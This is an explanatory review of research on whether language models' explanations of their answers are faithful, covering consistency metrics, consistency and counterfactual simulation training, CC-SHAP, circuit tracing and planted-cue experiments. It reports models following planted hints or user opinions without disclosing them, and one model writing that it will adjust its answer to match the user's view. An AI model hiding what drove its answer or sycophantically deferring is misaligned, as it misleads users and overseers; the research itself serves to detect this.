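The researchers had each model write 80 explanations of its answer to every training review, and ranked them by PEX. They paired explanations from near the top of the ranking with ones from near the bottom, then used direct preference optimization to make the model more likely to write the first kind and less likely to write the second. The test reviews were new to the models but came from the same two datasets, so the study doesn't show whether the gains carry over to another task.

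The researchers judged faithfulness using a teacher model and a student model. The teacher is the finetuned classifier, and the student is a copy of the original model from before finetuning. The student trains on just 10 or 20 reviews with the teacher's labels and explanations, then labels new reviews without seeing any explanations. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, measures how closely the student's labels match the teacher's.

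| Reviews and model | Average PEX, before → after | F1, student saw labels only | F1, ordinary explanations | F1, PEX-trained explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripAdvisor, Mistral | −5.6 → −0.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| TripAdvisor, Llama-2 | −3.9 → 2.7 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| TripAdvisor, Yi-1.5 | 1.3 → 5.1 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Amazon, Mistral | −6.5 → −3.7 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Amazon, Llama-2 | −4.4 → −1.8 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
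| Amazon, Yi-1.5 | −1.7 → 0.1 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

PEX rose in all six cases, although the average stayed below zero in three of them. The paper reports gains of 43.1% to 292.3%, but percentages are misleading for a score that can be close to zero. The 292.3% gain is a rise of 3.8 points from 1.3, while Llama-2's larger rise of 6.6 points is only 169%.

In every case, the students matched the teacher better than they did with ordinary explanations, by 1.5 to 9.7 F1 points. Zhao and Daumé interpret this as a gain in faithfulness because they assume that a more faithful explanation makes the model easier to predict. Their test therefore measures how well students predict the teacher, which could improve for another reason. The teachers scored 93–94 F1 against the true labels, so anything that helps a student recognise fake reviews also helps it match the teacher. For example, an explanation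 could point out that fake reviews lack specific details, which would help the student even if the teacher relied on something else.

The gains in F1 also don't follow the pattern one would expect if higher PEX caused them. Yi-1.5 on Amazon had the smallest rise in PEX and by far the largest rise in F1. The researchers suggest that its higher average score explains this, but six cases are too few to tell.

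### Training a model to ignore a cue

Related work addresses hidden influences on a model's reasoning. For example, if a user suggests a wrong answer, a model may adopt it and then write reasoning that defends it on other grounds. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 to reason as though the suggestion weren't there. The model first answered a question without a suggestion. The researchers then added a suggestion for a randomly chosen option and finetuned the model to reproduce its original reasoning. The method doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer.

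They trained on this one bias and tested on eight others, using tasks not in the training data. The biased reasoning rate is how much more often a model picks a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushes it toward that answer. As a control, they gave another copy of GPT-3.5 the same amount of extra training on its own answers to ordinary prompts.

| Source of bias | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
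|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt includes a flawed argument | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two texts to compare | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight biases not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The training clearly transferred to some other biases, but not to all. It also did not make GPT-3.5's answers more consistent when GPT-4 paraphrased the question. GPT-3.5 seems to have learned to ignore certain kinds of pressure rather than to be consistent in general.

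Chua and colleagues count the lower bias rates as a gain in faithfulness because the model's reasoning almost never mentioned the bias. They checked 1,040 biased answers by hand and, for most biases, found no mention at all. Reasoning that leaves out the user's suggestion is misleading if the suggestion decided the answer, but not if it had no effect. The method therefore makes the reasoning more accurate by changing the model's behaviour, but this doesn't show that the reasoning describes what did decide the answer.

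*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared training a model to produce consistent written output across prompts with training it to keep its internal activity consistent. Training on output protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but training on internal activity had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compared four consistency methods on five models and tested biases left out of training.

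According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), researchers have also used consistency training to stop a model's persona from drifting, and one study found that it can make existing misalignment worse. This is plausible because the method teaches a model to repeat its original response, including any flaws, in more situations.

### Training a model to disclose a cue

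Hase and Potts leave the model free to follow a cue, and reward reasoning that reveals whether it did. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, repeats these steps for up to six rounds:

1. The model reasons about a question that contains a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one option, and answers it. It also answers the same question without the cue.
2. A simulator reads the first question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the model answers without the cue. The reasoning earns a reward if the prediction is correct.
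3. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to make the cue's role explicit. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the correct answer.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely. Reasoning that changed the simulator's prediction, for better or worse, gets extra weight.

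One example is a post by someone who ate the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving. The user asks whether this was morally unacceptable and adds that they think the answer is "no". Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered "no" and reasoned that the act was minor. After training, it reasoned that the answer should be "yes", but then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and answered "no". A reader of the new reasoning can predict that the model would answer "yes" if the user hadn't given an opinion.

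Most cues leave the answer unchanged, so a simulator that always predicted "no effect" would usually be right. Hase and Potts therefore use a measure called G-mean:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})}$$

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detects. The false positive rate is the share of unaffected answers that the simulator wrongly attributes to the cue. A simulator that always predicts "no effect" has a recall of zero, and so a G-mean of zero.

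For gpt-oss-120b, training raised G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets, covering logic, ethics and law. Predictions made from the answer alone hardly changed, so the improvement came from the reasoning. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% with a false positive rate below 3%. (Those figures imply a gain of more than 50 points, above the published range, so they may come from a different run.)

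Asking for better reasoning was less effective than the researchers' training method. The best of four prompts, which described the whole test to Qwen3-235B, raised the model's G-mean by about 11 points, compared with about 36 for training. On MMLU questions, the researchers' method raised G-mean by 27 points, while verbalization finetuning, which trains a model on rewritten reasoning that mentions the cue, raised it by 5.

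The gains transferred to cues and datasets that the models hadn't trained on. On six unseen cues, G-mean for Qwen3-235B rose from 35% to 70%. The much smaller Qwen3-4B also started at 35% but reached only 61%. After gpt-oss-20b was trained on cued MMLU questions, its G-mean on three other datasets rose by 28 points for ethical questions, 35 for science questions and 47 for medical exam questions.

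The method didn't work for cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Even when the researchers trained the model on such cues, G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%. The model fit the training examples perfectly but didn't generalize to new questions. Earlier research has found that language models handle negation poorly, which may be part of the reason.

The results were also much weaker on general related questions, such as the same question about a different substance or with "most" changed to "least". Only part of the roughly 2-point gain mentioned earlier came from the reasoning. The advantage from reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI, and from 1.5 to 3 points on a set of questions about justice. On general MMLU questions, simulator accuracy fell slightly. The researchers trained separate models for cues and for general questions, and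 saw no transfer between them.

One experiment suggests why general questions are harder. The cue appeared in the related question instead of the first, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. It had to guess which cue would appear, and its reasoning didn't help if the guess was wrong. A general related question can likewise differ from the first in almost any way, and a short piece of reasoning can't cover every possibility.

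Faithfulness here again means that a simulator can predict the model's answers. The evidence is stronger than in the review study because the researchers also ran the question without the cue, so they know whether the cue made a difference. But the training changes the reasoning before the answer, so it may also change how the model reaches that answer. In the doughnut example, the trained model first works out its own view and then overrides it. That could be an accurate account of a new process rather than a better account of the old one.

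### Training a model to describe its own tendencies

Self-explanations can also describe how a model behaves in general. Pres and colleagues' method, Self-CTRL, rewards agreement between such a description and the model's behaviour in a separate session. They tested it on the refusal rules discussed earlier and on a task where they knew the correct description.

In one experiment, researchers finetuned a language model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half of the coins, the training data also stated the probability. For the other half, the model saw only the flips. It learned to produce realistic flips for these coins but gave poor answers when asked for their probability of heads.

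The researchers then rewarded the model for stating probabilities that matched its own flips, using 40 of the 50 coins whose probabilities it had never seen and holding out the other 10. On those 10, the $R^2$ between the stated probabilities and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always stating the average. A comparison model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins scored 0.62, so rewarding consistency worked about as well as supplying the correct answers. However, ten coins is a very small test, and reporting a single number is much easier than reporting a reason.

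For the refusal rules, the researchers left two categories of request out of training, hate speech and vulnerable audiences. Agreement between rules and behaviour improved in these categories too, but the same jury of language models that supplied the training reward also measured the agreement. A more convincing test used an outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read each rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse or accept if the rule were accurate. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 36% of the requests that its rules implied it would refuse. After the researchers trained the rules to fit its behaviour, it refused 92%, and it still accepted 99% of the requests it was supposed to accept.

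Rewarding agreement can also produce useless explanations. Pres and colleagues found that without safeguards, models often ended up giving the principle "be safe" for every kind of request, which can be read to fit almost any behaviour. To prevent this, they made the model state what it would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. They also chose jurors with conflicting ethical outlooks, who would tend to disagree about a vague rule.

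These measures weren't enough for Qwen3-8B, which complied with so many of the training requests that a vague rule fitted its behaviour as well as a precise one. A consistency reward can only improve the parts of an explanation that the training questions test.

### Training on unexpected behaviour

Planted cues and refusal rules are narrow settings in which researchers know what to look for. *Would this change your answer?*, released in August 2026, used behaviour nobody had planned, mostly from real conversations with users. In one case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when "hooked on" was changed to "love".

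The researchers found such cases with an automated procedure. They sampled 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a language model picked out unexpected behaviour. Another model then ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred. The experiments produced an explanation of the likely causes and a set of claims about which edits would matter. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15 points.

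The researchers used this material to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B in two separate ways. In prediction training, the model sees its own response and a proposed edit, and learns to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour by answering "yes" or "no". In explanation training, it learns to write the causes and the experiments that support them.

Prediction training made both models better at predicting their own behaviour on new cases, on conversations from a different source, and on planted cues, which the training had not targeted. On the new cases, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. But the improvement doesn't seem to come from self-knowledge. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well as Qwen3-8B did. The reverse test gave the same result.

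Explanation training was less successful. One test used moral questions where the user had stated an opinion. An accurate model should mention that opinion if it changed the answer, and not otherwise. The table shows how often the two versions of Qwen3-8B attributed their answer to the user's opinion.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | When the opinion had changed the answer | When it had not |
|---|---|---|
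| Predictions ("yes" or "no") | 82% | 9% |
| Written explanations | 84% | 82% |

The model trained to write explanations learned to mention the user's opinion but not to recognize when that opinion mattered. Someone who looked only at the first column would conclude that both kinds of training had worked. Qwen3.5-397B did better after explanation training, with 61% and 31%.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predict the effects of edits on held-out cases. Explanations from the untrained models gave no benefit over the conversation alone, while those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators and misled the strongest. Strong simulators already predict well from the conversation, so correct explanations can improve their predictions less and wrong ones can worsen them more.

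Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found a benefit for every model they tested, without any special training. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that the tasks may explain the difference. Mayne and colleagues' tasks mostly involved structured records, while the August study asked models to explain odd behaviour and mistakes in open-ended conversations.

The swap test by Mayne and colleagues supports this suggestion, because another model's explanation worked almost as well as the model's own. Most of the useful information was therefore general knowledge, which helps much less in explaining why one phrase turns a comedy into a tragedy. The choice of model is a less likely cause, since Mayne and colleagues found a benefit for every Qwen 3 model they tested.

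The August study also selected cases because they were unexpected, so its results apply to cases where a model is hardest to explain. Explanations of routine answers may be more useful, but a user or overseer is most likely to need an explanation when a model has done something strange.

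## Why consistency does not establish faithfulness

A high consistency score suggests that a reader can predict the model's answers from its explanation, but the explanation may still not describe how the model computes those answers.

Suppose a model has memorised separately whether each kind of bird can fly, and has no general rule. It has stored "yes" for sparrows, eagles and gulls, and "no" for penguins. When asked whether sparrows can fly, it looks up the answer, says "yes" and explains that all birds can fly. If the related questions are all about flying birds, such as eagles and gulls, it scores 100% for consistency. The score drops only if a question is about a flightless bird.

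Better questions would catch this model, but not one that has also memorised "yes" for penguins, ostriches and kiwis. That model answers "yes" for every bird on its list, just as a model that used the rule would. Its explanation is consistent with all of those answers but is still a false account of how the model got them.

### Same answers, different computations

In the notation of the precision formula, a perfect score means that

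$$o_{x'} = h_{e_x}(x') \quad \text{for every } x' \in C^*$$

The left side of the formula is the explained model's answer, and the right side is the answer a reader of the explanation predicts. The formula compares only these answers, on a finite set of questions, and not how the model or the reader arrives at them.

Inferring from a perfect score that an explanation is faithful therefore takes two steps. One is to generalize from the questions researchers asked to the ones they didn't. If an explanation implies answers to 20 yes-or-no questions and researchers ask eight of them, a perfect score is compatible with $2^{12}$, or 4,096, different sets of answers to the other 12. Most of those sets are bizarre, and further questions would rule them out.

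The other step is to infer the computation from the function, and asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help with this. The complete list and the general rule produce the same answers, so those answers aren't evidence for one over the other. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases like this, where the evidence fits more than one hypothesis equally well.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the research on faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They stated this assumption so that others could debate it. If it were true, we could infer faithfulness from consistency, but the two bird models are a counterexample.

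Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, produce such cases by editing facts a language model has learned. An unedited model should answer two when asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. A model edited to treat countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture should also answer two, but because it counts "countertop" and "kiwifruit" rather than "grape" and "kiwifruit".

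### Whether a faithful explanation has to be consistent

Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency a necessary but not sufficient test of faithfulness. The bird lists support the claim that it is not sufficient. But calling it necessary is too strong, at least for answers to related questions, because even when a model uses the reason it gives, its answers will match a careful reader's predictions only under three conditions.

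The stated reason has to cover the new case. Suppose a model says that sparrows can fly because they have light bodies and strong wings, and says that it used this reason to reach its answer. It then answers "no" when asked whether a sparrow with a broken wing can fly. A reader who applied the explanation mechanically would have predicted "yes". The explanation accurately described an ordinary case but left out the exceptions, as most explanations do.

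A consistency test also requires the model and the reader to share the same background facts. A model might apply the rule that all birds can fly, but take "kiwi" to mean the fruit. It then says that a kiwi can't fly, and the score records a mismatch even though the model followed its rule.

Finally, the model's answers have to be stable. If a model applies its rule but random sampling makes it say "no" one time in ten, its chance of a perfect score on eight questions is $0.9^8$, or 43%. Real models have this problem to a lesser degree. Mayne and colleagues calculated ceilings that imply even an ideal predictor would be right about 94% of the time for Qwen 3 32B and 97% for Gemma 3 27B.

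If all three conditions hold, a mismatch is evidence against the explanation. Researchers can check two of them fairly easily, by asking the model for the missing fact separately and by repeating each question. The explanation's scope is harder to check, because explanations seldom include their exceptions.

Zhao and Daumé go further, claiming that an explanation that doesn't support its own answer is logically unfaithful. They assume that a faithful explanation can't support both an answer and its opposite.

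It is reasonable to expect a good argument not to use the same reason for opposite verdicts, but a model may decide on the basis of a poor or incomplete argument. Suppose a classifier treats very positive language as a sign that a hotel review is genuine if the review also describes the room, and as a sign that it is fake if it doesn't. "The review uses very positive language" is then a true part of the reason for both verdicts. The explanation is less faithful because it omits the role of the room description, but it isn't false.

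There is a further gap between the premise and the PEX score, which depends on the model's confidence. A faithful explanation may only point to evidence in the review that the model has already used. In that case the explanation gives the model nothing new, so

$$M(a \mid q, e) = M(a \mid q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{PEX} = 0$$

The unfamiliar prompt could then push the score slightly below zero, so a negative score is evidence of unfaithfulness but does not prove it. Many of the scores in the study were too low for the prompt to be the only cause, so those explanations may well be bad.

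Zhao and Daumé also define a version of the score that fits their premise better. It compares how likely the model is to write an explanation for its own answer with how likely it is to write the same explanation for the opposite answer. They didn't use it in their experiments because the probability of a whole text is harder to estimate and depends on the text's length.

### Parcalabescu and Frank's objection, and CC-SHAP

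Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't measure faithfulness. The tests give a model specially designed inputs and check whether its outputs are consistent with each other, but they don't compare an explanation with what happens inside the model. The outputs could agree even if the parts of the network that produce an answer don't overlap with the parts that produce its explanation.

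Testing explanations for consistency has been compared to a police interrogation. A contradiction can expose the suspect, but a story that has held up so far may only mean that nobody has asked the right question. Finding that question can take years. For instance, researchers were slow to notice that systems trained to judge whether a premise supports a conclusion could often give the correct answer from the conclusion alone.

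Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the existing tests on the same 11 models, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. The models are now old (they include LLaMA 2, Mistral and GPT-2), but the results still show how much the tests can disagree. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 got 100% on two tests and 0% on three others. The researchers' edits mostly left its answers unchanged, which counts as a sign of faithfulness in some tests and of unfaithfulness in others.

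Because the tests disagree, they can't all be good measures of the same thing. The stronger conclusion, that none of them measures faithfulness, depends on the argument about internal processes. That argument applies equally to the consistency score, which wasn't one of those tests.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, goes a little further inside. Let $\phi_j^t$ be the estimated contribution of input token $j$ to output token $t$. The method rescales these contributions and averages them over the $T$ tokens of the output:

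$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_j^t$$

This gives one list of contributions for the answer, $c^P$, and one for the explanation, $c^E$. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j c_j^P\, c_j^E}{\lVert c^P\rVert\,\lVert c^E\rVert}$$

CC-SHAP ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose the words "Can", "sparrows" and "fly" contribute 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to the answer. If they contribute 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.95. If they contribute 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, so that the explanation depends mostly on "fly", CC-SHAP is 0.43.

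Parcalabescu and Frank report much lower averages for real models, between −0.37 and 0.35. The chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral mostly scored higher than the base versions, and they found no trend with model size.

CC-SHAP would not reliably detect the model with the memorised list. That model needs the word "sparrows" both to look up its answer and to write "all birds can fly", because it has to recognise a sparrow as a bird. The words' contributions to the answer and to the explanation could therefore match closely even though the model never used the rule. Parcalabescu and Frank accept this limit and describe CC-SHAP, like the other tests, as a measure of self-consistency, though one closer to the model's internal workings.

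Other researchers still measure faithfulness by self-consistency. Madsen and colleagues do so for the résumé test, and *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) adapts their method to written explanations. The model answers a question with its explanation supplied as a supporting passage. It then edits the explanation to support a different answer and, in a new session, answers again with the edited version. If the answer switches as intended, the original explanation counts as faithful. But a model that follows any passage in its prompt would pass, regardless of how it reached its answer before it saw the passage.

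Warnings about consistency, like claims for it, should be read with attention to how consistency is measured. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical decision support, describes consistency in its title as a misleading indicator of faithfulness. However, it measures the stability of explanations by how similar their texts are, not by whether they agree with answers to related questions.

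### Defining faithfulness by prediction

Mayne and colleagues reject the demand that a test of faithfulness examine the model's internals. They find Jacovi and Goldberg's definition compelling but too vague about how to measure faithfulness, so they base their own principle on prediction. They point to established methods such as LIME, which explain a complicated model by fitting a simple one that makes similar predictions near a given input. They also argue that people want explanations mainly to understand how a model generalises.

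On this view, underdetermination is not an objection. If the list and the rule give the same answers to every question anyone cares about, "all birds can fly" explains both equally well. Similarly, if a model adds numbers by one method but describes another, a reader of the description would still predict its sums correctly.

The principle, however, is only that faithful explanations help with prediction. Using prediction as a metric requires the converse, that explanations which help with prediction are faithful. Mayne and colleagues write that better prediction doesn't by itself confirm that an explanation contains the model's true decision-making criteria, which is why they ran the swap test. They wouldn't have needed it if by faithfulness they meant only successful prediction.

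A hypothetical case from Jacovi and Goldberg shows that explanations can be consistent and useful without being faithful. A system highlights the words that supposedly decided its answer, but it picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong, so every highlight misrepresents what influenced the answer. Users would still learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions. Anyone who knew the correct answer to a yes-or-no question could also use the highlights to predict the system's answer, since highlighted commas would mean it had given the other one.

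The two definitions are useful for different purposes. A hospital that wants to know whether a model will treat the next hundred patients as its explanations suggest needs explanations that predict the model's behavior on similar patients, and it can measure how well they do. For that purpose, the list and the rule would work equally well. The difference matters once someone changes the model or uses it in a new setting. Correcting the list's entry for penguins leaves ostriches wrong, while correcting the rule could fix both, and a newly discovered bird has no entry on the list. An overseer looking for a hidden motive also needs to know the actual process, because a model with such a motive might behave normally on every question the overseer thinks to ask.

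Using "faithfulness" only for the process and "simulatability" for the other property would be clearer. Hong and Roth come close to this by treating simulatability as a measure of how useful explanations are.

### How much a high score should change one's mind

A high consistency score can still be evidence of faithfulness without establishing it. Its strength depends on how much commoner high scores are among faithful explanations than among unfaithful ones. Write $F$ for "the explanation is faithful", $U$ for "it is unfaithful" and $H$ for "it gets a high score". Bayes' rule gives

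$$\frac{P(F \mid H)}{P(U \mid H)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(H \mid F)}{P(H \mid U)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the score is no evidence either way.

Suppose that half of a model's explanations are faithful, and that 80% of the faithful ones and 40% of the unfaithful ones get high consistency scores. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a high-scoring explanation has a two-in-three chance of being faithful, up from one in two.

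The choice of questions affects this ratio. A question about penguins can distinguish the rule from the first bird list, but a question about gulls has a ratio of 1 because the rule and the list both give "yes".

Suppose researchers train the model on the consistency score. Training rewards agreement however the model achieves it, for example by changing its answers while keeping the same explanation. Suppose training raises half of the low-scoring faithful explanations and half of the low-scoring unfaithful ones to a high score, without making any unfaithful explanation faithful.

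| | High scores among faithful explanations | High scores among unfaithful explanations | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a high-scoring explanation is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 67% |
| After training | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 56% |

The model's scores are higher after training, but a high score is now weaker evidence of faithfulness. If training raised every explanation to a high score, a high score would not help distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. In this example, a low score is still equally strong evidence of unfaithfulness, because unfaithful explanations are three times as likely as faithful ones to get a low score both before training (60% against 20%) and after it (30% against 10%).

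The same problem would affect NSG if developers used it as a training incentive, as Mayne and colleagues suggest. They would get explanations that make the model's behavior easier to predict, but would need another measure to find out whether those explanations were faithful.

The percentages in the example are invented, because researchers seldom know which explanations are faithful. Zaman and Srivastava partly address this problem by editing models. Two versions of a model answer "no" to "Is Paris the capital of France?", one because it was edited to give Berlin as the capital and the other because it was edited to give London. The explanation "Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second, so a good metric should score it higher for the first. Zaman and Srivastava measured how often seven metrics preferred the faithful explanation, on four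 tasks and two models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. No metric did significantly better than 50% on every task with both models.

When CC-SHAP was used to compare a faithful and an unfaithful post-hoc explanation from Qwen 2.5 7B on the fact-checking task, it scored the faithful one higher 55.4% of the time. Someone who had no idea which of the two was faithful and relied on CC-SHAP would have odds of about 1.24 to 1 of being right, so the score is very weak evidence here.

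Simulatability scored the faithful explanation higher in only 0.5–7.7% of cases. Most of the failures are probably ties, which count as failures here and would explain why the rate is far below chance. The simulator had to predict the answer to the original question, and both explanations lead it to answer "no". A related question such as "Is Berlin the capital of France?" should distinguish the two explanations, so this result does not show how well the consistency score works. It does show that a correct prediction is weak evidence of faithfulness when different explanations imply the same answer.

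### When training might make the stated reason real

The calculation for the trained model assumed that training made no unfaithful explanation faithful, which may be wrong. If a model has to give matching answers about bears, pigs and many other omnivores, learning one rule might be easier than memorising each answer. If the model then stated that rule, its explanation would be faithful, because training had changed the computation to match the explanation. The gains that Chen and colleagues found on unseen datasets fit this account, since memorised answers to training questions would not help there. But the gains could also come from narrower explanations or from answers that are easier for Claude-2 to predict.

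In the example, 50 of every 100 explanations were unfaithful before training. Training would have to make about 11 of those 50 faithful for a high-scoring explanation to be as likely to be faithful as before. If it made more than 11 faithful, a high-scoring explanation would be more likely to be faithful than before, despite the lower likelihood ratio.

The consistency score can't show whether finetuning made the model use its stated reasons, because the score rises either way. To find out, researchers would have to change a stated reason inside the model and see which answers change. They could take LLaMA-2 before and after EC-finetuning, edit the weights to remove the rule that omnivores can use chopsticks, and ask whether bears, pigs and other omnivores can use them. The answers should change together if the model uses the rule, but most should stay the same if it has a separate answer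 for each animal. If more answers changed together after finetuning than before, that would be evidence that finetuning had made the model use the reason it states.

Adding the new claim to the prompt would be simpler than editing the model's weights, but it would mainly test whether the model follows its prompt. Zaman and Srivastava tried a weight-editing method called MEMIT, which works only on facts that fit a rigid template. Researchers would also need to confirm that each edit had worked. When Zaman and Srivastava checked their main method, which edits through the prompt, the models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one in fewer than half of the analogy cases.

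## Experiments in which the cause of the answer is known

A faithful explanation describes what caused the answer, so researchers can check whether an explanation is faithful only if they learn the cause from another source. Asking more related questions of the same kind doesn't reveal the cause, because different computations can give the same answers. Researchers have instead looked inside the model, added a cause to the prompt, changed parts of a question one at a time, and trained a cause into the model.

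### Tracing the computation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Two paths work in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other finds the last digit from the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

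Anthropic suggests that the mismatch may come from training. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it has to develop its own internal method for adding.

A reader who believed the explanation would still correctly predict the model's answers to other sums. Carrying gives 75 for 47 + 28, and so does the model if it adds correctly. The explanation could therefore get a consistency score of 100% on ordinary two-digit sums while describing the wrong computation. Subtracting a baseline wouldn't reveal the error, because a simulator can do the sums without any explanation. The gain would be zero both for this explanation and for an accurate description of the two paths.

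Testing the model on longer sums might distinguish the two accounts. Carrying works for numbers of any length, whereas a rough estimate and a last digit give the right answer only if the estimate is within 5 of the true sum. If the model failed at ten-digit sums, the score would fall. The failures would suggest that something was wrong with the explanation, but they wouldn't reveal the two paths.

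A traced path is a hypothesis that researchers can test by changing the model's internal activity. When Claude names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the trace shows an intermediate step for Texas. Researchers replaced the model's concept of Texas with the one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

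Tracing can also support an explanation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the trace showed it finding the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, its written reasoning described a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one.

Tracing a model's computation is too slow for checking many explanations. Anthropic reports that a person needs a few hours to understand the trace of a prompt with only tens of words, so checking 100 explanations would take hundreds of hours. A trace also captures only a fraction of the computation, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

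### Planting a cue in the prompt

Adding a cause to the prompt takes far fewer resources. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They biased prompts toward particular answers, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority figure, and found that models followed the bias without mentioning it in their reasoning.

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) proposes two tests. In the first, an editing program inserts words that change the model's answer, and the researchers check whether the explanation reflects them. If inserting "tired" into "Can sparrows fly?" changes the answer to "no", the explanation should mention tiredness. In the second, the researchers build a new input from the reasons in the explanation and check whether the model gives the same answer. The second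 test resembles a consistency test and has the same weakness. A model with a memorised list of birds could pass it without using the reasons it gave.

Newer studies mostly use multiple-choice questions with a cue that points to a wrong option. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists several such cues. One is a sentence stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. Another is code, supposedly from the grading system, that accepts only C. If a model answers correctly without the cue and chooses C with it, the cue very probably caused the change.

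Young put six kinds of hint into 498 questions and tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Young also cites an earlier evaluation with the same kinds of hint, which found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Even those low rates may be an improvement on older systems, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models do.

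The result also depends on whether the researchers read the model's reasoning or the answer it wrote for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a reasoning model.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
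| Nowhere | 11.8% |

A user who saw only the final answer would have learned about the hint in about a third of these cases, compared with almost nine in ten for someone who could read the reasoning. Studies of the same model can therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they score its reasoning or the explanations it writes for users.

Measured faithfulness also depends on where the cue appears in the prompt and how explicit it is. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found this by varying both while keeping the underlying preference fixed.

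Researchers who know the cause of an answer still have to decide whether the explanation acknowledges it. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with others, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.06). The classifiers may disagree partly because an explanation can mention a cue without admitting its influence. In the steering study, the judge's instructions for the professor cue were to look for "any reference to a professor", so a model that followed the professor's opinion could pass by claiming to have ignored it.

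### Cue tests as consistency tests

In a planted-cue experiment, the model also answers a related question, which is the same question without the cue. If a model chooses C because the prompt says a professor favors C, but explains its choice with an argument about chemistry, a reader would expect it to choose C without the cue too. If it then chooses A, the explanation is both unfaithful and inconsistent with the model's answer to this one related question.

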